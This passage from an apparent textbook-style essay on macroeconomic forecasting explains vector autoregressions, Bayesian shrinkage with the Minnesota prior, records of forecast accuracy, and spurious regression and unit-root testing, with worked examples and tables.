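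Ta-Chung Liu, whose quarterly model was one of the seven that Cooper tested, argued in 1960 that the true equations contain many more variables than the builders included and are therefore under-identified. Sims credited him with this central point. Liu recommended forecasting from a reduced form fitted by least squares, without the builders' exclusions.

Sims explained why models with false exclusions can still be useful for forecasting. An unconditional forecast requires only the reduced form. False exclusions distort the reduced form, but they also leave fewer coefficients to estimate, and the reduction in noise can outweigh the distortion. Model builders probably notice and remove very false exclusions, because these make a model fit badly. False exclusions do more harm when economists use a large model to test one theory against another, because the result may depend on the exclusions.

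### How a vector autoregression works

Sims proposed estimating the reduced form directly and treating every variable as endogenous. In a vector autoregression (VAR), each of n variables depends on its own lags and on the lags of all the others:

yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + A₂yₜ₋₂ + … + Aₚyₜ₋ₚ + uₜ

Here yₜ is the list of the n variables in period t, c is a list of n constants, and each A is an n × n matrix of coefficients. The shocks u are uncorrelated over time, but shocks to different variables in the same period can be correlated. Economists call this model a VAR(p), where p is the number of lags.

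Sims fitted one VAR for the United States and another for West Germany, each using six quarterly series: the money supply, real GNP, unemployment, wages, prices and import prices. He compared eight lags with four and found that four were enough, so each model had 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 lag coefficients.

A VAR has no exogenous variables, so the forecaster does not have to guess next year's investment or tax rates, and the gap between *ex ante* and *ex post* forecasts disappears. VARs also usually omit the moving-average terms of ARIMA models, because with several variables those terms make the model's orders hard to choose and its coefficients hard to estimate, and a VAR with enough lags can approximate them.

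The economist can estimate each equation separately by ordinary least squares, as with any reduced form. Joint estimation would not help, even when the shocks are correlated across equations. Three-stage least squares gains precision by subtracting part of one equation's shock from another equation. In a VAR every equation has the same right-hand variables, and least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with those variables by construction, so the subtraction leaves the coefficients unchanged. In symbols, if X holds the right-hand variables and Σ is the covariance matrix of the shocks, the joint estimator is

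[Σ⁻¹ ⊗ X′X]⁻¹(Σ⁻¹ ⊗ X′)y = [I ⊗ (X′X)⁻¹X′]y

The matrix Σ cancels, leaving least squares applied to each equation separately. If the economist drops a variable from one equation but keeps it in another, Σ no longer cancels, and joint estimation can again be more precise.

### A two-variable example

Suppose that price inflation and wage growth, both measured as deviations from their means, follow a VAR(1):

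inflationₜ = 0.5 × inflationₜ₋₁ + 0.2 × wage growthₜ₋₁ + u₁ₜ

wage growthₜ = 0.1 × inflationₜ₋₁ + 0.6 × wage growthₜ₋₁ + u₂ₜ

Inflation is now 1 point above its mean and wage growth is 2 points above. The inflation forecast for the next quarter is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9, and the wage forecast is 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.3. The forecaster then puts these values back into the equations to forecast the quarter after, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.71 for inflation and 0.87 for wage growth.

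| Quarters ahead | Inflation | Wage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (known) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

How fast the forecasts return to the mean depends on the roots, or eigenvalues, of the coefficient matrix. These are 0.7 and 0.4, the solutions of (r − 0.5)(r − 0.6) − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0. The inflation forecast h quarters ahead is 1.67 × 0.7ʰ − 0.67 × 0.4ʰ. After a few quarters the 0.4ʰ term is almost zero, and both forecasts shrink by about 30% a quarter.

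A VAR(1) is stable, and therefore stationary, if all its roots are smaller than 1 in absolute value. With p lags, the condition is that every solution z of det(I − A₁z − … − Aₚzᵖ) = 0 is greater than 1 in absolute value. The solutions in the example are 1/0.7 and 1/0.4. The size of individual coefficients is a poor guide to stability. If both own-lag coefficients were 0.5 and both cross-coefficients were 0.6, the roots would be 1.1 and −0.1, and a joint rise in wages and prices would grow by 10% a quarter. Sims's American VAR had cycles that died out very slowly. Its projections looked sensible for about ten years, but then money, wages and prices drifted apart, and he called its very long-run behaviour nonsensical.

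The second variable may improve the forecasts only slightly, even when the VAR is exactly right. Suppose the two shocks in the example have equal variances and are uncorrelated. The best forecast of inflation from its own past alone then has an error variance about 6% larger than the VAR's, so the VAR cuts the RMSE by about 3%. It cuts the RMSE for wage growth by less than 1%. With 50 observations, the noise from estimating three unnecessary coefficients would cancel the gain for inflation.

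### Granger causality and impulse responses

One variable Granger-causes another if its past values improve the forecast of the other, given everything else in the model. Granger proposed this definition in 1969. In the example, wage growth Granger-causes inflation because its coefficient of 0.2 is not zero. Economists test for Granger causality by comparing the fit of the second variable's equation with and without all the lags of the first variable.

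Stock and Watson (2001), in *Vector Autoregressions*, ran such tests on a three-variable VAR of US inflation, unemployment and the federal funds rate (the Federal Reserve's main policy rate) from 1960 to 2000. Unemployment helped to predict inflation (p = 0.02), but the funds rate did not (p = 0.27). A test on one equation shows only whether a variable helps to predict one period ahead. The funds rate did help to predict unemployment, so it still affects inflation forecasts two or more quarters ahead through the unemployment forecast.

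Sims used the same idea to check assumptions in other economists' models. If output and unemployment are exogenous in a wage equation, past money, wages and prices should not help to predict them. Tests on American data strongly rejected this. Economists who fitted wage and price equations on their own, taking output and unemployment as given, therefore probably got biased estimates.

Economists also use VARs to trace an impulse response, which is the effect of a single shock on all the variables over time. In the example, a wage shock of 1 raises inflation by 0.2 in the next quarter and by 0.22 in the one after. In real data the shocks are correlated, so when money and output move together, for example, the economist has to decide how much of the movement to attribute to each shock. Sims put the variables in an order and let the earlier ones affect the later ones within the same quarter,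 but not the reverse. Six variables can be ordered in 720 ways, and the responses can differ between orders. Stock and Watson compared two assumptions about how the Federal Reserve sets interest rates. Under one, an unexpected one-point rise in the funds rate raised unemployment by about 0.2 points, mostly in the third year. Under the other, it raised unemployment by 0.5 points within a year. The choice of assumption doesn't change the VAR's ordinary forecasts.

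### Too many coefficients

A VAR with n variables and p lags has n(np + 1) coefficients, including the constants. Seven variables with four lags need 7 × 29 = 203 coefficients. The total grows with the square of the number of variables, while the number of observations stays the same.

| Variables | Lags | Coefficients per equation | Coefficients in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 39 |
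| 7 | 4 | 29 | 203 |
| 9 | 4 | 37 | 333 |
| 20 | 13 | 261 | 5,220 |
| 131 | 13 | 1,704 | 223,224 |

Thirty years of quarterly data give 120 observations for each equation, enough to fit 29 coefficients but not precisely. Sims saw that even his own six-variable system would probably forecast better with some form of shrinkage, which pulls estimated coefficients towards preset values. He suggested Bayesian methods. A Bayesian economist states beforehand which values of a coefficient are plausible (the prior) and combines this with the data.

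### The Minnesota prior

Robert Litterman, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, worked out a prior that suits most economic series. It starts from the idea that a random walk is a fair first description of almost any of them. In *Forecasting With Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (Litterman, 1986), the prior for each equation has three parts:

- The coefficient on the variable's own first lag is probably close to 1, and all the others are probably close to 0.
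- Coefficients on longer lags are more likely to be close to 0 than those on shorter lags.
- Coefficients on other variables are more likely to be close to 0 than those on the variable's own lags.

The prior treats each coefficient as a draw from a normal distribution. For the coefficient on lag l of variable j in the equation for variable i, the mean is 1 if j = i and l = 1, and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation is

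λ/l if j = i

θλσᵢ/(lσⱼ) if j ≠ i

The number λ sets the overall tightness, and θ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the extra tightness on other variables. The ratio σᵢ/σⱼ compares the typical size of shocks to the two variables. Without it, measuring GNP in dollars instead of billions of dollars would change the strength of the prior. The prior leaves the constants free.

In his first experiment, Litterman preferred a value of 0.2 for both λ and θ. These values put a 95% probability on the coefficient on a variable's own first lag being between about 0.6 and 1.4 before the economist looks at the data. The standard deviation is 0.05 for the coefficient on the own fourth lag, 0.04 for the first lag of another variable with shocks of the same size, and 0.01 for that variable's fourth lag.

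The estimate for one equation is then

b = (X′X + σ²V⁻¹)⁻¹(X′y + σ²V⁻¹m)

where m holds the prior means, V is a diagonal matrix of the prior variances, and σ² is the variance of the equation's shock. As λ shrinks to zero the forecasts become those of random walks with drift, and as it grows without limit the estimates become those of least squares.

With a single coefficient, the formula gives an average of the least-squares estimate and the prior mean, each weighted by one over its variance. Suppose least squares puts the effect of another variable's first lag at 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2, and the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The prior mean then gets a weight of 625 and the least-squares estimate a weight of 25, so the final estimate is about 0.01. If the standard error were 0.02, the least-squares estimate would get a weight of 2,500 and the final estimate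 would be 0.24.

Economists can impose the same prior by adding artificial observations to the data. To express the belief that the coefficient on a variable's own first lag is near 1, they add an observation in which the variable and that lag both equal σᵢ/λ and everything else is zero. Least squares on the combined data gives the Bayesian estimate.

### Why biased coefficients can forecast better

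Shrunken estimates are biased toward the prior mean, but they vary less from sample to sample, which can lower their mean squared error by more than the bias raises it.

The table gives the mean squared error if an economist keeps a coefficient's least squares estimate, halves it, or drops the variable. The estimate is unbiased and has a standard error of 0.2.

| True coefficient | Keep the estimate | Halve the estimate | Set it to zero |
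|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.073 | 0.250 |

Halving the estimate is better than keeping it whenever the true coefficient is smaller than about 0.35 in size. Dropping the variable is best when the coefficient is tiny, but it increases the forecast error much more than halving does if the economist is wrong about that. Wrongly excluding variables could therefore improve the large models' forecasts, but shrinkage is a better way to get the same benefit. Litterman pointed out that including a variable in the usual way treats its coefficient as completely unknown, while leaving it out treats the coefficient as known to be exactly zero. Economists' knowledge is nearly always between the two.

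Litterman tested the idea on artificial data with six explanatory variables, drawing the true coefficients at random so that later variables tended to matter less. With 13 observations and a lot of noise, least squares on all six variables had a mean squared error of 4.23. The best least-squares model, which used only the most important variable, had an error of 0.90, and the Bayesian estimate had an error of 0.62. Litterman admitted that the comparison favoured the Bayesian method because the prior matched the distribution that generated the coefficients. With a prior variance four times too large, the Bayesian error rose to 0.81, still lower than that of any least-squares model. The advantage disappeared when the data were plentiful and had little noise.

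Real data gave a similar result. Litterman fitted a seven-variable VAR with six lags to US data starting in 1948, then forecast up to eight quarters ahead from successive dates between 1971 and 1975. The table gives the RMSE divided by that of the no-change forecast, averaged over the eight horizons.

| Variable | VAR without prior | VAR with prior (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Real GNP growth | 1.20 | 0.70 |
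| Inflation | 1.14 | 0.92 |
| Unemployment | 1.62 | 0.76 |
| Investment | 1.39 | 1.13 |
| Change in inventories | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Commercial paper rate | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| Money supply | 0.91 | 0.26 |

Without the prior, the VAR was less accurate than the no-change forecast for five of the seven variables. The figure for money is very low mostly because the money supply grows steadily, which makes the no-change forecast a weak benchmark. Values of λ between 0.1 and 0.5 gave similar results, so the forecaster does not need to know the exact best value.

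### Five years of forecasts in real time

Litterman had seen the 1971–75 results when he chose λ, so he ran another test on 1976–79 using only data that professional forecasters had at the time. The Bayesian VAR's inflation forecasts were the most accurate at every horizon, ahead of those from two commercial firms, Data Resources (DRI) and Chase Econometrics. DRI's unemployment forecasts were more accurate than the Bayesian VAR's.

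From May 1980 he sent out monthly forecasts from a six-variable version: real GNP, the GNP deflator (a broad price index), business investment, the Treasury bill rate, unemployment and the money supply. He never adjusted them by judgement. The first forecast showed unemployment rising from about 6% to above 11% by the end of 1982, while the commercial firms expected a peak between 7.5% and 8.2%. It peaked at 10.8% in late 1982.

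The table compares the RMSEs for the five years to early 1985. Errors are percentages of the level for GNP and the deflator, and percentage points for unemployment.

| Variable | Quarters ahead | Bayesian VAR | Chase | DRI | Wharton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GNP | 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Real GNP | 4 | 1.83 | 2.69 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Real GNP | 8 | 2.96 | 3.58 | 3.65 | 3.48 |
| GNP deflator | 1 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
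| GNP deflator | 4 | 2.97 | 1.43 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| GNP deflator | 8 | 8.03 | 4.21 | 4.22 | 4.31 |
| Unemployment | 1 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Unemployment | 4 | 0.92 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Unemployment | 8 | 1.70 | 1.94 | 2.02 | 1.67 |

Litterman's VAR forecast real GNP better than the commercial forecasters did from two quarters ahead onwards, and it was roughly level or better on unemployment. These results suggest that, at least for that period, Lawrence Klein and others were wrong to think that time-series methods were useful only at short horizons and that predicting turning points required a structural model. Litterman's forecasts took about three minutes to produce on a personal computer, whereas clients paid thousands of dollars a year for the commercial ones.

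The VAR forecast inflation poorly, though inflation was the variable it had forecast best in the 1976–79 test. It projected accelerating prices while inflation was falling, and its errors a year or more ahead were about twice those of the firms. To judge whether chance could explain the gaps, Litterman simulated the RMSEs his method would have if the estimated model were true. The inflation gap was more than two standard errors at every horizon. The VAR's advantage on real GNP was between 1.2 and 1.6 standard errors at horizons of four to seven quarters, which is only suggestive. Five years of monthly forecasts also contain much less information than their number implies, because neighbouring forecasts share most of their errors and the period covers little more than one deep recession and recovery.

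Many readers had complained that the VAR's forecasts were too volatile. Litterman replied that the commercial forecasters had a reason to stay close together, since a firm loses credibility if it stands alone and is wrong. In his charts the outcome often lay well outside the range of the three firms' forecasts, so this range misled businesses that used it to measure uncertainty. The VAR was the closest of the four in 35% of 1,604 forecasts, compared with 27% for DRI, 22% for Wharton and 16% for Chase. This count favours a forecaster who differs from the rest, because firms that bunch together split the wins.

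### What happened when the record grew longer

In a 1990 article, Stephen McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, extended the comparison to the end of 1989. He compared the Bayesian VAR with the average of four forecasters who used judgement to adjust their models. These figures are the VAR's RMSE divided by the forecasters' average RMSE, so a figure below 1 means the VAR was more accurate.

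| Variable | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 1.25 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Real GNP | 1.11 | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| Treasury bill rate | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.35 |
| GNP deflator | 1.19 | 1.96 | 2.13 |

The VAR kept its lead on unemployment at long horizons but lost most of its lead on real GNP. Its forecasts of business investment were the most accurate in the early 1980s and the least accurate later in the decade. The comparison slightly favors the VAR because its operators issued five of the later forecasts further into the quarter, when more data were available.

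McNees also scored the simple one-variable equations that Nelson had been running since 1976. Four quarters ahead, their RMSE for the GNP deflator was about 6% above the judgemental average, while the VAR's was nearly double that average. For real GNP, their RMSE was 14% above the average and the VAR's was 7% below it. The periods differ, because Nelson's record starts four years earlier, but the other variables in the VAR seem to have helped it forecast output, and something in it seems to have made its price forecasts worse than those of a simple equation.

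Litterman later found that adding the exchange rate and stock prices would have cut the one-year inflation RMSE by 32%. This is weak evidence, because he looked for the variables after the model's inflation forecasts had failed. Later changes to the model included new statistical procedures from Sims in 1987. McNees sensibly concluded that even a mechanically run VAR is not free of human judgement, because judgement goes into the model's design.

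### Did the VAR know anything the other forecasts did not?

Two forecasts can have similar RMSEs for different reasons, so a comparison of RMSEs does not show whether one contains information that the other lacks. Ray Fair, who built a structural model of the United States, and Robert Shiller devised a test for this. Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, regressed the actual change in output on the changes that two forecasters had predicted:

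actual change = α + β × (first forecast) + γ × (second forecast) + error

If γ is zero, the second forecast adds nothing to the first. If both coefficients are positive, a combination is better than either forecast alone. Each forecast used only data from before the forecast period, and the models were re-estimated every quarter from 1976 to 1986. The VAR included Sims's six variables and the Treasury bill rate, with a Litterman-type prior.

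The VAR forecasts of real GNP added nothing to those of DRI and Wharton one quarter ahead, but got a weight of about a third four quarters ahead. The commercial forecasters had evidently missed little useful information in the VAR's variables. Forecasts from Fair's model, run without judgement, added information to the commercial ones at both horizons.

In *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models*, Fair and Shiller (1990) applied the same test to Fair's model and several VARs. They used the 1976 version of the model, so that it could not benefit from later experience, and forecast its 106 exogenous variables with autoregressions. Fair (1988) summarised the early results of this work in *VAR Models as Structural Approximations*. The structural model's forecasts contained information that the VAR forecasts lacked, and the VAR forecasts added very little to them.

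The builder of the winning model helped to run this contest, but McNees's figures give the result some independent support. From 1983 to 1989, Fair's published, unadjusted forecasts of real GNP were more accurate than the average judgemental forecast at all but the shortest horizon, though they were worse for unemployment and interest rates. Structure therefore seems able to add information about output, at least in one carefully maintained model, but neither approach was better for every variable.

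### Large Bayesian VARs

Economists long thought that shrinkage could handle only small systems. When Litterman himself built a 40-variable model, he went back to exclusions and allowed only about ten variables in each equation. Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010), in *Large Bayesian Vector Auto Regressions*, showed that the exclusions were unnecessary if the economist tightens the prior as the number of variables grows.

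Bańbura and colleagues built four VARs with 3, 7, 20 and 131 monthly US variables and 13 lags each. Every forecast used the latest ten years of data, so each equation in the largest VAR had 1,704 coefficients and only 120 observations. Least squares cannot produce a unique estimate with so few observations, because infinitely many sets of coefficients fit perfectly. They chose the prior's tightness, λ, for each model so that its fit to the data of the 1960s matched that of the three-variable VAR without a prior. This stopped the bigger models from gaining an advantage by fitting noise. They then forecast employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate up to a year ahead, from 1970 to 2003.

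The largest VAR forecast better than the small ones, but the 20-variable VAR did nearly as well, and adding detailed data on individual industries helped little. The test used revised data from a single source, not the versions forecasters had at the time, so it is weaker evidence about real forecasting than Litterman's five-year record.

Most economic series rise and fall together over the business cycle, so heavy shrinkage does not destroy the useful information. If 20 series all carry the same signal, coefficients of 0.02 on each have the same combined effect as a coefficient of 0.4 on one. The noise is mostly specific to each series, so it tends to average out. This would not hold for variables that had little in common.

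### Is forecasting without theory a weakness?

*Defining and Improving the Accuracy of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1986), itself a study of a VAR, describes such methods as "atheoretical" and in a sense a return to "measurement without theory". The second phrase comes from Koopmans's 1947 attack on economists who charted business cycles without a model of behaviour. The criticism has some force when economists use a VAR to explain events. Thomas Cooley and Stephen LeRoy argued in 1985 that reading an impulse response as the effect of a policy is a structural claim, which needs identifying assumptions just as the old models did. Choosing an order for the variables is such an assumption, even if the economist presents it as a technical step. In the same year Edward Leamer objected to the word "causality" in Granger's definition and preferred "precedence". One variable can help to predict another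 without causing it, as a weather forecast helps to predict rain.

Fair tested the criticism on artificial data, which he generated from his own model with all the shocks set to zero. He fitted eight-variable VARs to the data and used each one to estimate the effect of a $10 billion rise in government spending. In his model, output rose by $8.3 billion in the first quarter and $11.8 billion in the second. A VAR with four lags gave $6.2 billion and $7.7 billion, and it showed wages and prices falling, whereas in his model they rose. Since there were no shocks, these errors came entirely from the variables that the VAR left out and from its linear form. The experiment assumes that Fair's model is the true economy, but it shows how large a small VAR's errors about policy can be even when the data contain no shocks.

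None of this is an objection to using a VAR for unconditional forecasts. Sims replied that forecasting does not ordinarily require structural identification, and that the same is true of some policy questions. If a government has often changed a sales tax for reasons unrelated to the market, the reduced form will predict the effect of another change. Separate supply and demand curves are necessary only when the tax is new. Twenty years later, Stock and Watson similarly judged VARs reliable for describing data and for forecasting, but thought that questions of cause and effect still needed economic theory or knowledge of institutions.

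### What VARs assume, and how failures show

A VAR can use only the information in its own variables. Early VARs showed prices rising after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. The likely reason, which Sims suggested in 1992, is that the Federal Reserve raised rates because it saw signs of future inflation in data that the VARs omitted. This omission makes the impulse response misleading, but the forecast is still usable because high rates did precede inflation. Omitting a variable harms the forecast when that variable would have helped to predict the others.

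**A VAR needs enough lags.** If it has too few, its shocks are correlated over time, which harms the estimates as it does in a simultaneous system. Forecasters can check the residuals, as Box and Jenkins did, or test a longer model against a shorter one, as Sims did. Forecasters who use the Minnesota prior have less need to choose the number of lags, because they can include many and let the prior shrink the coefficients on the distant ones.

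A VAR is linear, so it treats booms and recessions alike, as a one-variable autoregression does. Taking logarithms allows for proportional growth but not for limits or thresholds. For example, a VAR can forecast an interest rate far below zero with no warning in its output.

A standard VAR assumes that its coefficients stay constant over time. Sims split his American sample at 1971 and found a difference between the two parts that would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples. Most of the difference came from the import-price equation, around the commodity boom of 1973–74. Without that equation, the probability was 7%. With so many coefficients and so little data, he doubted that anyone could tell whether those in the other equations had shifted or a few quarters had been unusual. Stock and Watson later found widespread instability in small VARs. The typical symptom is a run of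 inflation forecasts that are all too high, like Litterman's in the early 1980s. Forecasters have since allowed the coefficients to drift.

The prior has to suit the variables. The Minnesota prior treats every variable as close to a random walk, so for variables that return quickly to a mean, Bańbura and colleagues set the prior mean of the variable's own first lag to 0 instead of 1. The economist has to decide which variables these are. The prior also leaves the constants free, so it does not stop a VAR from projecting an implausible trend far into the future.

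**Stationarity.** If a VAR is stable, its forecasts return to a fixed mean. But Sims and Litterman put several trending series into their VARs in logged levels, and Litterman's prior is centred on a unit root. Least squares can still produce useful forecasts from such data, but the usual tests, including those for Granger causality, may give misleading p-values. Differencing every series first makes the tests reliable again but loses the long-run information in the levels.

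## What goes wrong when a series has no fixed level to return to?

Two unrelated series can rise and fall together for decades. *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) gives the example of the Church of England's share of all marriages and the death rate, which both fell between 1866 and 1911 and had a correlation of 0.95. Yule thought the correlation meant nothing, although by the usual formula the odds against getting such a figure by chance from 46 unrelated pairs of observations were many millions to one.

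The formula assumes that each observation is independent of the one before. A share that falls for years without a break provides much less evidence than 46 independent draws. To measure the effect, Yule built unrelated artificial series of three types, partly by drawing numbered counters from a bag, and calculated 600 correlations for each type, using ten observations per series.

| Type of series | Correlations beyond ±0.7 | Correlations beyond ±0.9 |
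|---|---|---|
| Independent values | 2% | 0.2% |
| Running totals of independent values (random walks) | 21% | 3% |
| Smoother series, whose changes are also correlated over time | 70% | 37% |

Yule blamed nonsense correlations mainly on the smoother series. He thought random walks gave widely scattered correlations but did not "tend definitely to mislead". He also expected the correlation between marriages and deaths to disappear in a much longer record. Later work showed that, for random walks, he was too optimistic on both points.

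### Regressions between unrelated random walks

In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974), Granger and Newbold generated two independent random walks of 50 values each, regressed one on the other, and tested whether the slope was zero. They did this 100 times. A valid test at the 5% level would have rejected a zero slope in about 5 of the runs, but theirs rejected it in 76. The t-statistic (the estimated slope divided by its standard error) averaged 4.5 in absolute size, when it should have averaged 0.8. They calculated that a researcher would need a t-statistic of about 11.2, not the usual 2, to call such a slope significant.

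Adding more unrelated random walks to the right-hand side made the results worse.

| Unrelated explanatory series | Runs with a false relation | Average R² (adjusted) | Average Durbin–Watson statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 0.88 |

R² is the share of the variation in the left-hand variable that the regression explains. The Durbin–Watson statistic is the sum of the squared changes in the residuals divided by the sum of the squared residuals. It is close to 2 when residuals are uncorrelated from one period to the next, and close to 0 when each residual is almost the same as the last. A value of 0.32 implies a correlation of about 0.84 between neighbouring residuals.

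A high R² with a low Durbin–Watson statistic is a warning sign, and Granger and Newbold found this combination in many respected publications. Their most extreme example had an R² of 0.99 and a Durbin–Watson statistic of 0.093. They also cite a regression of British consumption on autonomous expenditure (spending that does not depend on current income) and the money stock for 1947–62. In levels, the adjusted R² was 0.99 and the Durbin–Watson statistic was 0.59. In year-to-year changes, the adjusted R² fell to −0.03 and the Durbin–Watson statistic rose to 2.21, so the apparent relation vanished.

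Such an equation also forecasts badly. Suppose it gives 100 for a series that now stands at 110, and the residuals follow a random walk. If the explanatory variable doesn't change, the equation predicts a fall of 10 next period. But the residual has no tendency to return to zero, so the no-change forecast of 110 is better.

Granger and Newbold recommended differencing any variable that is highly correlated with its own past. When they regressed the changes in one random walk on the changes in another, they found a false relation in 8% of runs, close to the expected 5%. They did not consider differencing a cure for everything, and suggested estimating models in both levels and changes and comparing the results.

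### Why a larger sample makes it worse

A false relation normally becomes easier to detect with more data, but Peter Phillips proved in 1986 that this is not so for unrelated random walks. According to Fuleky's summary of the result, the t-statistic grows without limit as the sample grows, and the R² does not shrink to zero.

A random walk of 200 steps has swings as long, relative to its length, as those of a 50-step walk, so the estimated slope between two such walks varies as much with 200 observations as with 50. The usual standard error, however, shrinks with the square root of the sample size, because its formula treats every observation as new evidence. Four times as much data halves the standard error and doubles the typical t-statistic, so if the average is 4.5 with 50 observations, it will be about 9 with 200 and 45 with 5,000. Sample correlations also do not converge to a fixed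 value as the sample grows, so Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, separates the correlation in a sample from any correlation in the process that generated it.

*Illustrating Spurious Regressions* (Giles, 2015) defines a spurious regression as one between non-stationary series that are not cointegrated. Phillips showed that the Durbin–Watson statistic tends to zero in such a regression as the sample grows, so the statistic becomes more useful for detecting one with more data. Cointegrated series share a long-run relation, which a regression in levels can estimate.

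### The Dickey–Fuller test

Economists needed a way to tell whether a series has a unit root. David Dickey and Wayne Fuller published the standard test in 1979. It subtracts last period's value from both sides of an autoregression:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = a + g × yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here g is the autoregressive coefficient minus 1, so it is −0.2 for the autoregression in the first example, which has a coefficient of 0.8, and 0 for a random walk. The economist estimates the equation by least squares and rejects a unit root if the t-statistic on g is negative enough.

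The 5% cut-off for a one-sided t-test on an ordinary coefficient is −1.65 in large samples. For the Dickey–Fuller test it is −2.86, or −3.41 if the regression includes a time trend. An economist who used −1.65 in the regression without a trend would reject a true unit root nearly half the time.

Least squares tends to underestimate the autoregressive coefficient of a random walk because it measures the series against its own sample average. The average of any finite stretch of a random walk lies somewhere in the middle of the path. After its highest point in the sample, the series must be lower, so it seems to be returning to the average, and the regression estimates a pull towards a mean that doesn't exist. In samples of 100 observations from a random walk, the estimated coefficient averages about 0.95, not 1. The software company Estima describes these estimates as strongly skewed to the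 left. Dickey and Fuller had to work out new cut-offs for testing whether the coefficient is 1, partly by simulation. *Likelihood Ratio Statistics for Autoregressive Time Series with a Unit Root* (Dickey and Fuller, 1981) does the same for a joint test that the intercept is zero and the coefficient is 1.

Most economic series need more than one lag. An autoregression with two lags,

yₜ = b₁yₜ₋₁ + b₂yₜ₋₂ + eₜ

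is the same as

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = (b₁ + b₂ − 1)yₜ₋₁ − b₂(yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂) + eₜ

The series has a unit root if b₁ and b₂ add up to 1. With coefficients of 1.3 and −0.3, for example, each change is 0.3 times the last change plus a shock, and the last level doesn't pull the series in any direction. With coefficients of 1.3 and −0.35, the last level pulls the series back weakly, with a coefficient of −0.05. The economist adds the lagged change to the regression and tests the coefficient on the lagged level, because leaving the lagged change out would make the residuals correlated and the cut-offs wrong. This version, with as many lagged changes as the series needs, is the augmented Dickey–Fuller test. Its result can depend on how many lags the economist adds and whether the regression includes a trend.

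### Nelson and Plosser, and Perron's reply

In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser applied the test to 14 annual US series, including output, prices, wages, employment and stock prices, each between 62 and 111 years long. The test rejected a unit root only for unemployment. Many economists had assumed that output fluctuates around a fixed trend line. After this result, they increasingly modelled growth rates and changes instead of levels.

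A series that moves around a fixed level or line can look like a random walk if that level or line shifts once. Suppose a series fluctuates around 100 for 50 years and around 80 for the next 50, and its yearly deviations from those means are independent with a standard deviation of 3. Someone who fits a single mean gets about 90, so the series is above that mean for the first 50 years and below it for the next 50. The estimated autoregressive coefficient is about 0.9, and the Dickey–Fuller t-statistic is about −2.3, which is not enough to reject a unit root, even though no shock except the shift lasted longer than a year.

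In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1989) proved that the standard tests fail in this way even in very large samples, and developed tests that allow for one break. When he allowed for a drop in level at the 1929 crash, he rejected a unit root for 11 of Nelson and Plosser's 14 series. He also rejected it for postwar quarterly output when he allowed the trend to become flatter in 1973. In his interpretation, the crash and the 1973 oil price shock were the only shocks with lasting effects.

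Perron stated that this conclusion depends on accepting that the two events came from outside the process that generates ordinary fluctuations. He also knew the dates before he ran the tests. A search through a random walk will usually find a date when a break seems to explain its path, so a test needs stricter cut-offs when the researcher picks the date by looking at the data. Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses*, estimated the break date from the data and could not reject a unit root in postwar output for five of seven countries, including the United States. For Japan, their results suggested fluctuations around a shifted trend.

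Perron was clearly right that a break can make a series appear to have a unit root when it doesn't. His claim that most of the series are stationary around a trend line with a break is less well supported, and it is of limited use to forecasters. A forecaster who treats 1929 as a one-off leaves similar events out of the forecast range, and a new break after the forecast date would make the forecast fail whatever the tests showed.

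### Can the tests tell 0.95 from 1?

Failing to reject a unit root is weak evidence that one exists. Suppose the true autoregressive coefficient is 0.95 and the economist has 100 observations. Stock (1991), in *Confidence intervals for the largest autoregressive root in U.S. macroeconomic time series*, shows that the median Dickey–Fuller statistic is then −2.06. The test rejects the unit root at the 5% level only when the statistic is below −2.86, which happens in only about one sample in eight.

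Stock used the statistic to calculate a range of coefficients that are consistent with the data. For the median sample in this example, the 90% range runs from 0.86 to 1.02. With a coefficient of 0.86, a series closes half of any gap in under five periods. With 0.95 it takes between 13 and 14 periods, and with 1 it never does. The data are consistent with all three coefficients, which imply very different forecasts. For US real output in Nelson and Plosser's data, the range was about 0.6 to 1.04. For consumer prices, with 111 annual observations, it was 0.90 to 1.04.

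Collecting data more often hardly helps, because the power of the test depends mainly on the sample size multiplied by the distance between the coefficient and 1. With 25 years of quarterly data and a coefficient of 0.95, that product is 100 × 0.05 = 5. Monthly data for the same series would give 300 observations but a coefficient of about 0.983, so the product would still be about 5 (300 × 0.017). More years of data would help, but a longer period is more likely to contain a break of the kind Perron described.

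### Forecasting out of a recession

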